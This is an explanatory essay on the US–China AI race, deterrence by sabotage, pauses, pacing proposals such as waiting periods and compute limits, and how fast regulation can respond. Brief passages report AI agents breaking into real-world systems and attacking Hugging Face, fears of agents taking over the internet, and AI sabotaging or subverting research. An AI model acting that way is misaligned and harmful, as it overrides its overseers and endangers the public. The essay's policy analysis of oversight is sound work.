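In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. His main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, and Iraq lost more than 3,000.

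Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, a little over ten times the usual pace. At that pace, a two-year lead would amount to just over 20 years of normal progress, about the technological gap between the two sides in the Gulf War, while a two-month lead would amount to less than two years. He still thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because the first superintelligences might disable a rival's forces by hacking, or threaten its leaders with small swarms of drones, before the leading country had re-equipped its own army.

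He also argued that a long lead makes AI safer, because the leader can slow down and still stay ahead. If a country with a two-year lead pauses for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its AI is under control, it is still 18 months ahead afterwards. With a two-month lead, the same pause would leave it four months behind. But a government might refuse to give up any of its lead, especially in a fast takeoff, when each month is worth the most.

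American officials have used similar language. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they set out the four assumptions behind it:

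1. It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing, or probably will.

On these assumptions, two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each country, and only their order matters.

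| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this leaves out much of the danger of racing, including war, misuse and loss of control. Suppose that danger takes 1.5 points from both countries whenever either of them races. A country that races alone now gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 it gets if both hold back. If the other country races, it gets 0.5 by joining in and −1.5 by holding back. Each country would therefore race if it expected the other to, and hold back otherwise, so a government that announces a race may make the fourth assumption true.

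Advocates of racing can reply that slowing down would do little for safety. Researchers who try to keep AI under human control need powerful models to study, and may need the models' help with the research. This is a reason to doubt that every month of delay is useful, but it doesn't justify going as fast as possible, because people also need time to use what they learn from one model before they build the next.

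A faster takeoff makes winning alone more valuable, but it also leaves less time to correct a mistake that could harm both countries.

### How far behind China is

None of the recent estimates of America's lead is close to the two years that Aschenbrenner wanted. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. If the pace of progress at the leading American companies has doubled, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, an eight-month lead equals 16 months of progress at the old pace.

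The gap seemed to narrow over the summer. The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and the model soon ranked third in the world, according to the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the American lead as "all but erased". The gap remained large in hacking, which matters more for a military advantage than a general ranking does. The British and American testing institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker than the newest frontier models.

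Other estimates measure the gap in performance instead of time. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported a gap of about 3% by October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages are hard to convert into months because the gap shrinks as the best models approach a test's maximum score, even if the follower is as many months behind as before. Comparisons of released models also miss the stronger ones that American companies use internally.

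Washington is trying to widen the gap by restricting chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Chinese companies had used these data centres to avoid import restrictions. People quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that if Moonshot lost this access entirely, it would expect the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

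American companies are also getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Business Times reports that this has helped delay the next large model from Z.AI, another Chinese company. But companies that are short of chips have more reason to use them efficiently. Z.AI says its latest model performs as well as models three to four times its size.

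Chip controls could matter more once AI does most AI research. A country with half as many chips could run half as many automated researchers and experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, its software would then improve half as fast from the same starting point. The lead of the country with more chips would lengthen, and each month of it would represent more progress. Theft could cancel much of this advantage. Aschenbrenner warned that a rival who stole an automated researcher could start its own intelligence explosion, and might be less cautious about it.

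### Deterrence by sabotage

If a lead in AI can let one country dominate its rivals, they have a strong reason to attack before it does. Aschenbrenner wrote that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous". He proposed offering China a deal once an American victory was certain, in which the United States would promise to share the benefits and not to interfere in China's affairs. China would have to trust that promise even though the United States would no longer need to keep it.

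In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang instead proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country bid for dominance, others would sabotage its AI project. They might start by covertly disrupting its training runs and, if that failed, attack its data centres. Since each country would expect this, none would gain by trying.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that such threats are realistic because frontier AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide or put underground. It suggests that a sensible trigger would be a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation without people. It also argues that the danger of a pre-emptive attack comes from the race itself, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce that danger.

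In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, but AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. A country can replace a destroyed data centre. The attacker also risks a much larger war, since American policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

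Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague limits can still deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no country has used one to take down the American power grid. They add that MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance, so it doesn't require the certain retaliation that nuclear deterrence depends on. That answers part of the objection, but a country would still have to believe that attacking the project would work and that the resulting war would stay limited.

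Wildeford and Delaney also question whether there would be anything to deter, because they saw China as only about six months behind and the gap as stable. In a comment on their article, a defender of MAIM replies that if AI research accelerated, a small gap in time could become a large gap in capability. The table of leads above supports this reply if growth accelerates.

Sabotage therefore works as a deterrent only at intermediate takeoff speeds. If AI improves slowly, no lead is threatening enough to justify an attack, and if it improves too fast, nobody can respond in time. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that AI could go from automated research to superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. A government that needs three months to discover a project, agree on a response and carry it out could stop an intelligence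 explosion that took a year, but not one that took six weeks.

A rival government would also have to see the explosion begin. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the plan's supporters underestimate how hard this would be. A software-driven explosion would be especially hard to detect because it could happen inside existing data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them.

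### A leader that nobody can check

Winning would not help if the winner lost control of its AI. Buterin argues that building up one dominant AI, on the assumption that it will do what its makers want, could make the world less safe, because nobody else would be strong enough to respond if that assumption were wrong. He therefore considers the belief that America must beat China dangerous in itself, and wants the technology to spread widely enough to preserve a balance of power.

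This balance would be hardest to keep when it mattered most. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin said that a world of many competing AIs could easily be unstable, because one of them might pull far ahead. He also gave the usual argument for having fewer, which is that a single project in charge would face less pressure to cut corners, and people might still be able to shut it down in an emergency. But a project racing towards dominance doesn't offer these benefits until it has won, and by then its AI may be too powerful to shut down.

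### When factories set the pace

Strong physical limits make a lead less valuable. If military technology improved at only 1.5 times its old pace, a country would need a lead of more than 13 years to recreate the 20-year gap of the Gulf War. Software could still advance much faster, so hacking is an exception. But most of the ways Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power need hardware, such as millions of tiny drones to find hidden weapons and thousands of interceptors for each missile. Wildeford and Delaney think nuclear powers could probably protect enough of their weapons to retaliate.

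Slow construction also gives a follower time to copy a design and, if it builds faster, to start production first. Suppose an American company finishes designing a military robot, and China steals the design six months later. Each country starts building a factory as soon as it has the design. If construction takes nine months in China and two years in America, in line with Denain and Rivière's figures, the Chinese factory opens after 15 months and the American one after 24.

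Once automated industry is growing exponentially, a follower can make up for a later start if its initial industry is larger. The table shows how much larger it would have to be.

| Time for industry to double | To cancel an eight-month lead | To cancel a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.3 times as large | 2 times as large |
| 1 year | 1.6 times as large | 4 times as large |
| 6 months | 2.5 times as large | 16 times as large |

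At Binder's estimate of roughly one doubling a year, an industrial base 1.6 times as large would therefore cancel a lead of the size CAISI measured. Industrial capacity could affect the race in AI as well as the race in weapons. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that over the previous decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the whole United States possessed, and he thought this might let China build the largest data centres first.

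A slower race could still turn violent. Factories and power stations are easier to see than algorithms, and a rival would have years to attack them. But it would have less reason to attack, because falling a few months behind would no longer put it behind permanently.

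## Pauses and paced development

A country that can fall a few months behind without losing permanently can also risk slowing down. It could pause, stopping work on more capable AI for a time, or pace that work by deliberately setting its speed. The benefit of either would depend on takeoff speed and on when the delay comes.

### What a month buys

The table shows how much a one-month delay adds to the time from the arrival of AI that can do all AI research to the arrival of superintelligence, if the delay falls within that period.

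| Takeoff | Length of the interval | Added by a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 months | 33% |
| Intermediate | 2 years | 4% |
| Slow | 10 years | 0.8% |

In a fast takeoff lasting three months, a one-month pause would add a third to the time people have to check whether AI is safe, but a government might need more than three months just to agree on one. An intermediate takeoff leaves time to arrange a pause of six months or a year. In a slow takeoff, laws and defences already have years to adapt, so a short pause adds little. If AGI hardly speeds up physical technology, as on the flattest of Cotra's three curves, a pause would mainly postpone AI's benefits.

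A month's pause long before an intelligence explosion would delay every later event by a month, but the dangerous period would be just as short. Researchers would also have less to study than in a later pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to show what could go wrong with stronger ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Stronger models can also help with safety research. If they made safety researchers three times as productive, researchers could do as much safety work in a month's pause as they previously did in three months.

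A month's pause is harder to secure later in development, however, because rivals then have the most to gain by carrying on, and staff may depend on AI that they can't fully trust. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, gives another reason to pause early, which is that engineered disease may become more likely as more people get access to capable AI. If so, the world would face more of this risk during a late pause than during an early one.

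### The overhang objection

Critics of pausing worry that unused chips, called a compute overhang, will build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump in progress when it ends. Suppose the computing power available for training triples every year, and governments ban larger training runs for two years while chip factories keep working. When the ban ends, a company can immediately use nine times as much computing power. Two years of progress might then arrive in a few months, without the intermediate models from which people would have learned what to expect. Better algorithms can build up in the same way.

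OpenAI once used this argument in favour of building AGI soon. Its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* reported that many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination, partly because the overhang would be smaller. But rapid progress in AI attracts investment, which pays for more chips, so hurrying towards AGI could also make the later takeoff faster.

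The same link weakens the objection to pausing. Companies that can't train larger models have less reason to buy chips, although they still want some to run the models they have. Even a full overhang doesn't make any level of AI arrive earlier than it would have without the ban. In the example, the ninefold jump only takes training to where it would have been anyway, so people still get up to two more years to prepare. The main loss is experience with the models in between. Governments could avoid that loss by limiting training growth to threefold a year once the ban ends, but they would have to keep enforcing the limit for as long as the spare chips lasted.

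As a small example, Anthropic is delaying its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The AI Futures Project estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though it thinks that figure is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the training run will start later but with better algorithms.

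### From the July letter to Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of slowing AI research, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it was published, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later 1,171. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

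OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Both later paused some training after their AI agents broke into real-world systems. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, hoped that next time a company would pause before losing control of anything.

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with countries such as China. White's *AI leaders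 support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that other major developers backed the call, but policymakers were divided.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) gave the details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and resident evaluators, and would also limit development itself in two ways. First, developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen this period substantially. Second, the government could block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Meanwhile, Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period.

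Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that AI can turn out well.

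The AI Futures Project replied the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the waiting period but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so the project wants an international deal. It proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

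According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants development to stop until alignment and security are much better.

### How much a waiting period slows progress

The effect of a wait is easiest to calculate if each generation of AI needs the full help of the one before, so that no useful work happens during the wait:

1. If a generation takes T days to build and the company then waits W days before using it, each cycle takes T + W days.
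2. The company completes 365 ÷ (T + W) generations a year.
3. The wait therefore cuts the number of generations by a share of W ÷ (T + W). With a 120-day cycle, a 14-day wait cuts it by 14 ÷ 134, or about 10%. A wait of 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, cuts it by 75 ÷ 195, or about 38%.

The table gives the number of generations a year for shorter cycles as well.

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait | 90-day wait |
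|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Almost none | No limit | 26 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

A wait between model generations that barely slows developers today would restrict them much more during an intelligence explosion. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, however quickly a company could build them, but each generation could still be a large improvement over the last.

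In practice, researchers would keep working with the newest model that had completed its wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence) uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate how much difference this makes. Lifland made similar estimates, generously assuming that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

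| Wait before use in AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The total delay can exceed the wait itself because developers build every generation with help from an older model. As research accelerates, a 60-day-old model falls further behind the newest one.

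Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. These delays are all much shorter. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's 14 days to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop.

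Häggström supposes, optimistically, that an explosion would take six more generations of Claude. If all useful work stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and six waits of 75 days would add 450, enough to provide the extra year that Amodei wants. Whether the longer waits would add four months or fifteen depends on how much researchers can do without the newest model, which nobody outside the companies can easily measure. Even a short wait would let people test each model before it could influence its successor.

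Someone would have to check that a company was really waiting. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that the company send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The company could then use that version only for safety tests until the testing period ended. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90, and the auditor could release a version early in an emergency, for instance to counter a harmful model. The company could keep training the model meanwhile, because a ban on further training would build up an overhang of algorithms and encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing.

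### Limiting the computing power for research

A waiting period is one of three kinds of pacing that Leicht (2026) distinguishes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. Leicht thinks governments will eventually need to combine them.

| Kind of pacing | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input limit | A company may use only a small share of its chips for AI research | It may label research as something else |
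| Safety gate | A model must pass a safety standard before development continues | Nobody can yet measure the risk reliably |
| Speed limit | A new model may not help with AI research for 60 to 90 days | Research continues with older models |

Leicht considers a pause a blunder, because development would later resume from a worse position. But he expects American politicians to slow AI soon, with or without a deal with China. If nobody has prepared a good way to do this, politicians may shut down a company or two, or simply ban the use of AI to improve AI. Pacing could appeal even to people who want AI to advance, because it might prevent a harsher crackdown.

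He also separates pacing from safety rules. Someone could oppose every safety standard and still want more time between models, so that defenders can fix the software flaws one model finds before an open-weight model can find them. The case for pacing doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, because AI may already be outpacing Congress if passing a law takes longer than building a new model.

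The AI Futures Project prefers input limits to Amodei's safety gates. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that companies might be required to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research. The proposal would make companies publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, to stop them from disguising other work as safety research.

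That would leave 5% for making AI more capable. If a company now uses 50% for this, its research compute would fall to a tenth. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would then run at about 35% of its old pace if researchers and their AI assistants still did as much work as before. But the assistants also run on chips, so once AI did nearly all the research, its labour would fall to a tenth too, and so would the pace of progress. An input limit would therefore slow progress most during the kind of explosion it is meant to prevent. It would also restrict experiment compute, which Tadepalli thinks accounts for part of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

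A fixed share would become less restrictive as companies bought more chips. If total computing power grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on it has, 5% of the total would equal 50% of the original total after about 20 months. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government measure AI capabilities regularly and adjust the shares.

They also propose two alternatives. Companies could do AI research using only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would also delay when an AI is capable enough to sabotage that research. Or independent assessors could enforce a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. At that level, the chance would be 11% over a year and 45% over five years, so even a limit that sounds strict could allow a lot of risk if it applied for long.

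### Whether rivals would hold back

Limits on American companies would do little if another country ignored them. But Carlsmith, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, thinks the dangers of racing could give each country reason to hold back if the other does. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence alone, 60% if the rival builds it first and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival will rush, you have a strong reason to rush too. But if the rival is willing to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

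Whether you would still rush depends on how bad the rival's victory would be. If extinction is worth 0, a world led by your country 1 and a world led by the rival v, then rushing alone is worth 0.5. If mutual restraint leads to an outcome halfway between those two worlds when extinction is avoided, it is worth 0.9 × (1 + v) ÷ 2, which is more than 0.5 if v is above about 0.11. A country with these beliefs would hold back as long as its rival did, unless it thought a world led by the rival was almost as bad as extinction.

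Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. But leaders might reject the numbers. A leader who thought the chance of extinction was close to zero would rush regardless of what the other country did.

Each side would need a way to detect cheating. Chips are fairly easy to control, because a few companies make them and large data centres use a lot of electricity. Algorithms are much harder to control. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Chan and colleagues give a faster rate, with a halving every four and a half months. The table uses both rates to show how long a secret project would need to catch up if the leader paused completely.

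| Secret project's computing power, compared with the leader's | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1% | 4.4 years | 2.5 years |

Real projects would probably take longer, since they would have few chips for experiments and fewer new ideas to copy during a pause. Automated research could speed them up. Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could probably prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips, but is much less confident about decades. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite a treaty against it. Making sure nobody anywhere was working on algorithms would require a level of surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself.

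A deal would also need a way to let safe development resume. Within one country, a company can show its safety case to a regulator that isn't competing with it. But an international body would employ people from rival countries, and a safety case might reveal algorithms those countries want, so the leading country might have to give up much of its lead to get its next model approved.

A 2025 proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues would ban further progress by treaty. This would postpone the problem, but someone would have to solve it before the ban broke down. Carlsmith also suggests that countries could build approved data centres where others could easily attack them if an agreement collapsed, so that the threat of sabotage would support a deal rather than replace it.

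### Slowing down without China

If no deal is possible, the United States could still slow its own companies. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) argues that it can, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power. That advantage amounts to a lead of years, whereas its lead in research is only a few months. Even if China matched the best American model, the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

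More copies of a model help an economy or an army, but one copy of a dangerous model may be enough for a serious cyberattack. A very strict limit could also cancel the American research advantage over China. If both countries now used the same share of their chips for research, cutting the American share to a tenth of that would leave them with about the same number of research chips. China might then catch up by copying what American companies had already found.

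Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This argument is more convincing while China is behind. Once China caught up, it would have little left to copy, and its pace would depend on its own research.

Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking China's cooperation on safety. He welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far less than the deal Lifland wants, but governments could use one without first agreeing on how fast AI should advance.

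### What a delay costs

Even a pause that every country obeyed would postpone AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so if superintelligence could end ageing and disease, each year of delay would lead to many preventable deaths.

Bostrom has analysed this trade-off for people alive today and, according to Carlsmith, concludes that a pause of more than a few years would rarely be in their interest, even if the initial risk from AI were very high. A year's delay is worthwhile for them only if it reduces their chance of being killed by AI by more than their chance of dying from something else in that year, so the case for a pause depends on how quickly the risk falls.

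Suppose five years of safety research would cut AI risk from 20% to 15%, or one percentage point a year. That would justify the delay if people's yearly risk of death is 0.75%, Carlsmith's figure, but not if it averages 2.5%, Bostrom's figure. Delay looks much better if future generations are included, because the relevant risk is then that some other disaster ends civilisation while people wait. Carlsmith puts that risk at about 0.1% a year, and thinks the first few years of extra safety research could easily reduce the risk from AI by more. The gain would shrink once researchers had solved the easier problems.

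Pausing AI development delays its benefits less when they also depend on slow physical work. New medical treatments, for example, are already held back by laboratory work and clinical trials. If companies stopped building stronger models for a year but scientists kept using the existing ones, much of that work would continue, and new treatments might arrive less than a year late.

Carlsmith worries more about who would gain power. An international slowdown might put all advanced AI in a single project, or depend on one country with enough military strength to enforce it. If only democracies held back, authoritarian governments could have time to catch up. He still wants governments to "build the brakes" so that they can slow AI if the evidence justifies it.

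### Evidence that would justify slowing down

People disagree about what that evidence would be. Amodei and Lifland would act on signs that AI research is accelerating, together with incidents that have so far done little damage. Narayanan, who expects a much slower takeoff, would consider slowing AI down if its progress shifted the balance in cybersecurity towards attackers.

The regular contests that Narayanan proposed could show whether this was happening. The case for slowing down would grow stronger if defenders kept losing ground with each new generation of models, even after having time to adopt the previous one. AISI's tests and the attacks of 2026 don't settle the question.

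Evidence of this kind takes time to collect. If contests took place every three months and people wanted to see defenders do worse three times in a row, they would need four contests over nine months. That would leave plenty of time to respond in a ten-year takeoff, but if research went from full automation to superintelligence in three months, the trend would appear too late for a pause to help.

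## Regulation before and after harm appears

A government can restrict AI after it has done visible harm, or it can act earlier on a forecast. Waiting lets it write rules for a known problem and avoids restricting something that may prove safe. Acting early might prevent the first disaster, but the rules may target the wrong danger. The choice depends mainly on whether small accidents would come first and get worse over several years, so that people could learn from them, or whether the first serious accident would be a catastrophe, in which case the rules would have to exist already.

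### How long a law takes

The choice also depends on how quickly a government can respond. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law's dates in the table come from BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Date | The RAISE Act | Some of OpenAI's releases since the previous date |
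|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2025 | Introduced | |
| 19 December 2025 | Signed | GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2 |
| 27 March 2026 | Final, amended version signed | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| 1 January 2027 | Takes effect | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |

The whole process, from the bill's introduction to the day it takes effect, takes just over 21 months. Chan and colleagues report that the length of task AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that pace, task length would grow 128-fold over the process. California's own law, SB 53, took just under a year, but the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

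Suppose a legislator introduces a bill as soon as a harm becomes noticeable, and the harm keeps growing until the law takes effect. The table compares this case with one where an agency already has the power to act and needs only a month to use it.

| Time for the harm to double | Growth before a new law takes effect (21 months) | Growth before an agency acts (1 month) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.8 times | 1.03 times |
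| 1 year | 3.4 times | 1.06 times |
| 6 months | 11 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 128 times | 1.3 times |

Waiting for harm to appear is fairly safe in the first row and very dangerous in the last, unless an agency already has the necessary power. If the harm arrives all at once, even that agency will act too late.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's programme

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to spread over decades, so they think governments will have time to learn. They propose gathering evidence, making society more resilient, and avoiding restrictions that concentrate power.

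In the *Asterisk* conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, Narayanan recommended going beyond benchmark scores with uplift studies, separate measurements of AI reliability, and regular contests between automated attackers and defenders. He thinks such work would probably reveal a growing danger early, and that if no warning came, it would most likely be because people had not measured the right things.

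Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, no matter who has dangerous capabilities. For example, Narayanan wants governments to spend heavily on preparing for pandemics. This spending is easier to justify than restrictions on AI because it would be useful even if forecasts about AI were wrong.

Narayanan thinks many proposed safety measures could make society more fragile. If a government keeps strong models from most people, nobody builds defences against weaker versions of the problem. When the restriction fails, people face a very strong model without any practice. If a restriction had a 10% chance of failing each year, it would have only a 35% chance of lasting ten years.

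Restrictions can also concentrate power in the few companies and officials allowed to handle the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures designed for superintelligence could make matters worse if AI turns out to be more ordinary. Narayanan adds that governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they restricted people's freedom because of speculative risks with no known probability. Even SB 1047, a fairly weak attempt at regulation, drew opposition from both companies protecting their interests and scholars who objected on principle.

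Narayanan says the argument for acting without any measurable warning has the same structure as an argument for costly preparations against aliens who might land tomorrow. The comparison has weakened since 2025, because the acceleration of AI research can be measured, and METR has begun to measure it inside Anthropic.

### When small failures come too late

Cotra replies that the main disagreement is about how quickly the risks would emerge and how much warning people would get. If people need six months to notice, understand and fix a new kind of failure, a ten-year takeoff leaves time for twenty rounds of this and a two-year takeoff for four. A three-month takeoff would end halfway through the first round.

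People may be able to learn less than the amount of time suggests. If companies used their best models mainly for their own research, as Cotra fears, outsiders would see few of the intermediate failures that Narayanan's programme relies on.

To test that programme, Cotra asked whether Narayanan would support a pause if a randomised trial found that AI could guide ordinary high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan hoped that earlier tests would have revealed the trend, and preferred to secure the supply of materials, which seemed easier to control. When Cotra asked what should happen if the first test showed this capability, Narayanan accepted that some kind of pause could be justified if the evidence was strong enough and a pause would keep the capability from attackers.

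So the two differ less about what to do with strong evidence than about whether it would arrive in time.

### Preparing for an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. They set out three priorities:

1. **Visibility.** Governments should see how far companies have automated AI research. Companies would report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. Independent evaluators might also test models before a company used them internally, or work inside the company, as American nuclear inspectors do at power stations.
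2. **Steering and constraint.** Governments should develop ways to control how quickly companies scale up automated research. They could require safety measures before development continues, limit how much capabilities may grow in a given period, or prepare to pause particular work in data centres. They could also fund useful work that the market neglects, and negotiate with other countries to reduce the risk of war.
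3. **Adaptation.** Governments should write emergency plans, learn to use AI safely in their own work, and protect checks on power. Citizens might need timely access to capable AI to detect and challenge unlawful uses of it by the state.

The case for visibility holds even if an explosion is unlikely. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. If the share grew at a constant percentage rate, it rose about sevenfold every three months. A regulator who received quarterly reports could have seen 2% in one and 14% in the next.

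The earlier paper *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 detailed metrics. Because some would reveal commercial secrets, it suggests that governments collect four of them confidentially: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, how companies divide their computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. No single metric is enough, since AI making more of the important decisions while people also found more defects in its work would be more worrying than either change alone.

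### What current laws ask for

California, New York and Illinois now have similar laws for the largest AI developers. The table compares their requirements with the indicators that Chan and colleagues call for in their September paper.

| Purpose | Indicators to report | What the state laws require |
|---|---|---|
| To judge how likely an explosion is | How much computing power, data, tasks AI can't do and slow processes such as training runs limit progress; how spending is divided among people, experiments and running AI researchers | Nothing specific |
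| To detect its start | Share of research contributions made by AI; how fast algorithms become more efficient | Nothing specific |
| To judge human oversight | How companies decide to use a model more widely inside; AI's part in high-stakes research decisions; how people oversee it; incidents involving internal models | A published safety framework, confidential risk summaries and reports of serious incidents |

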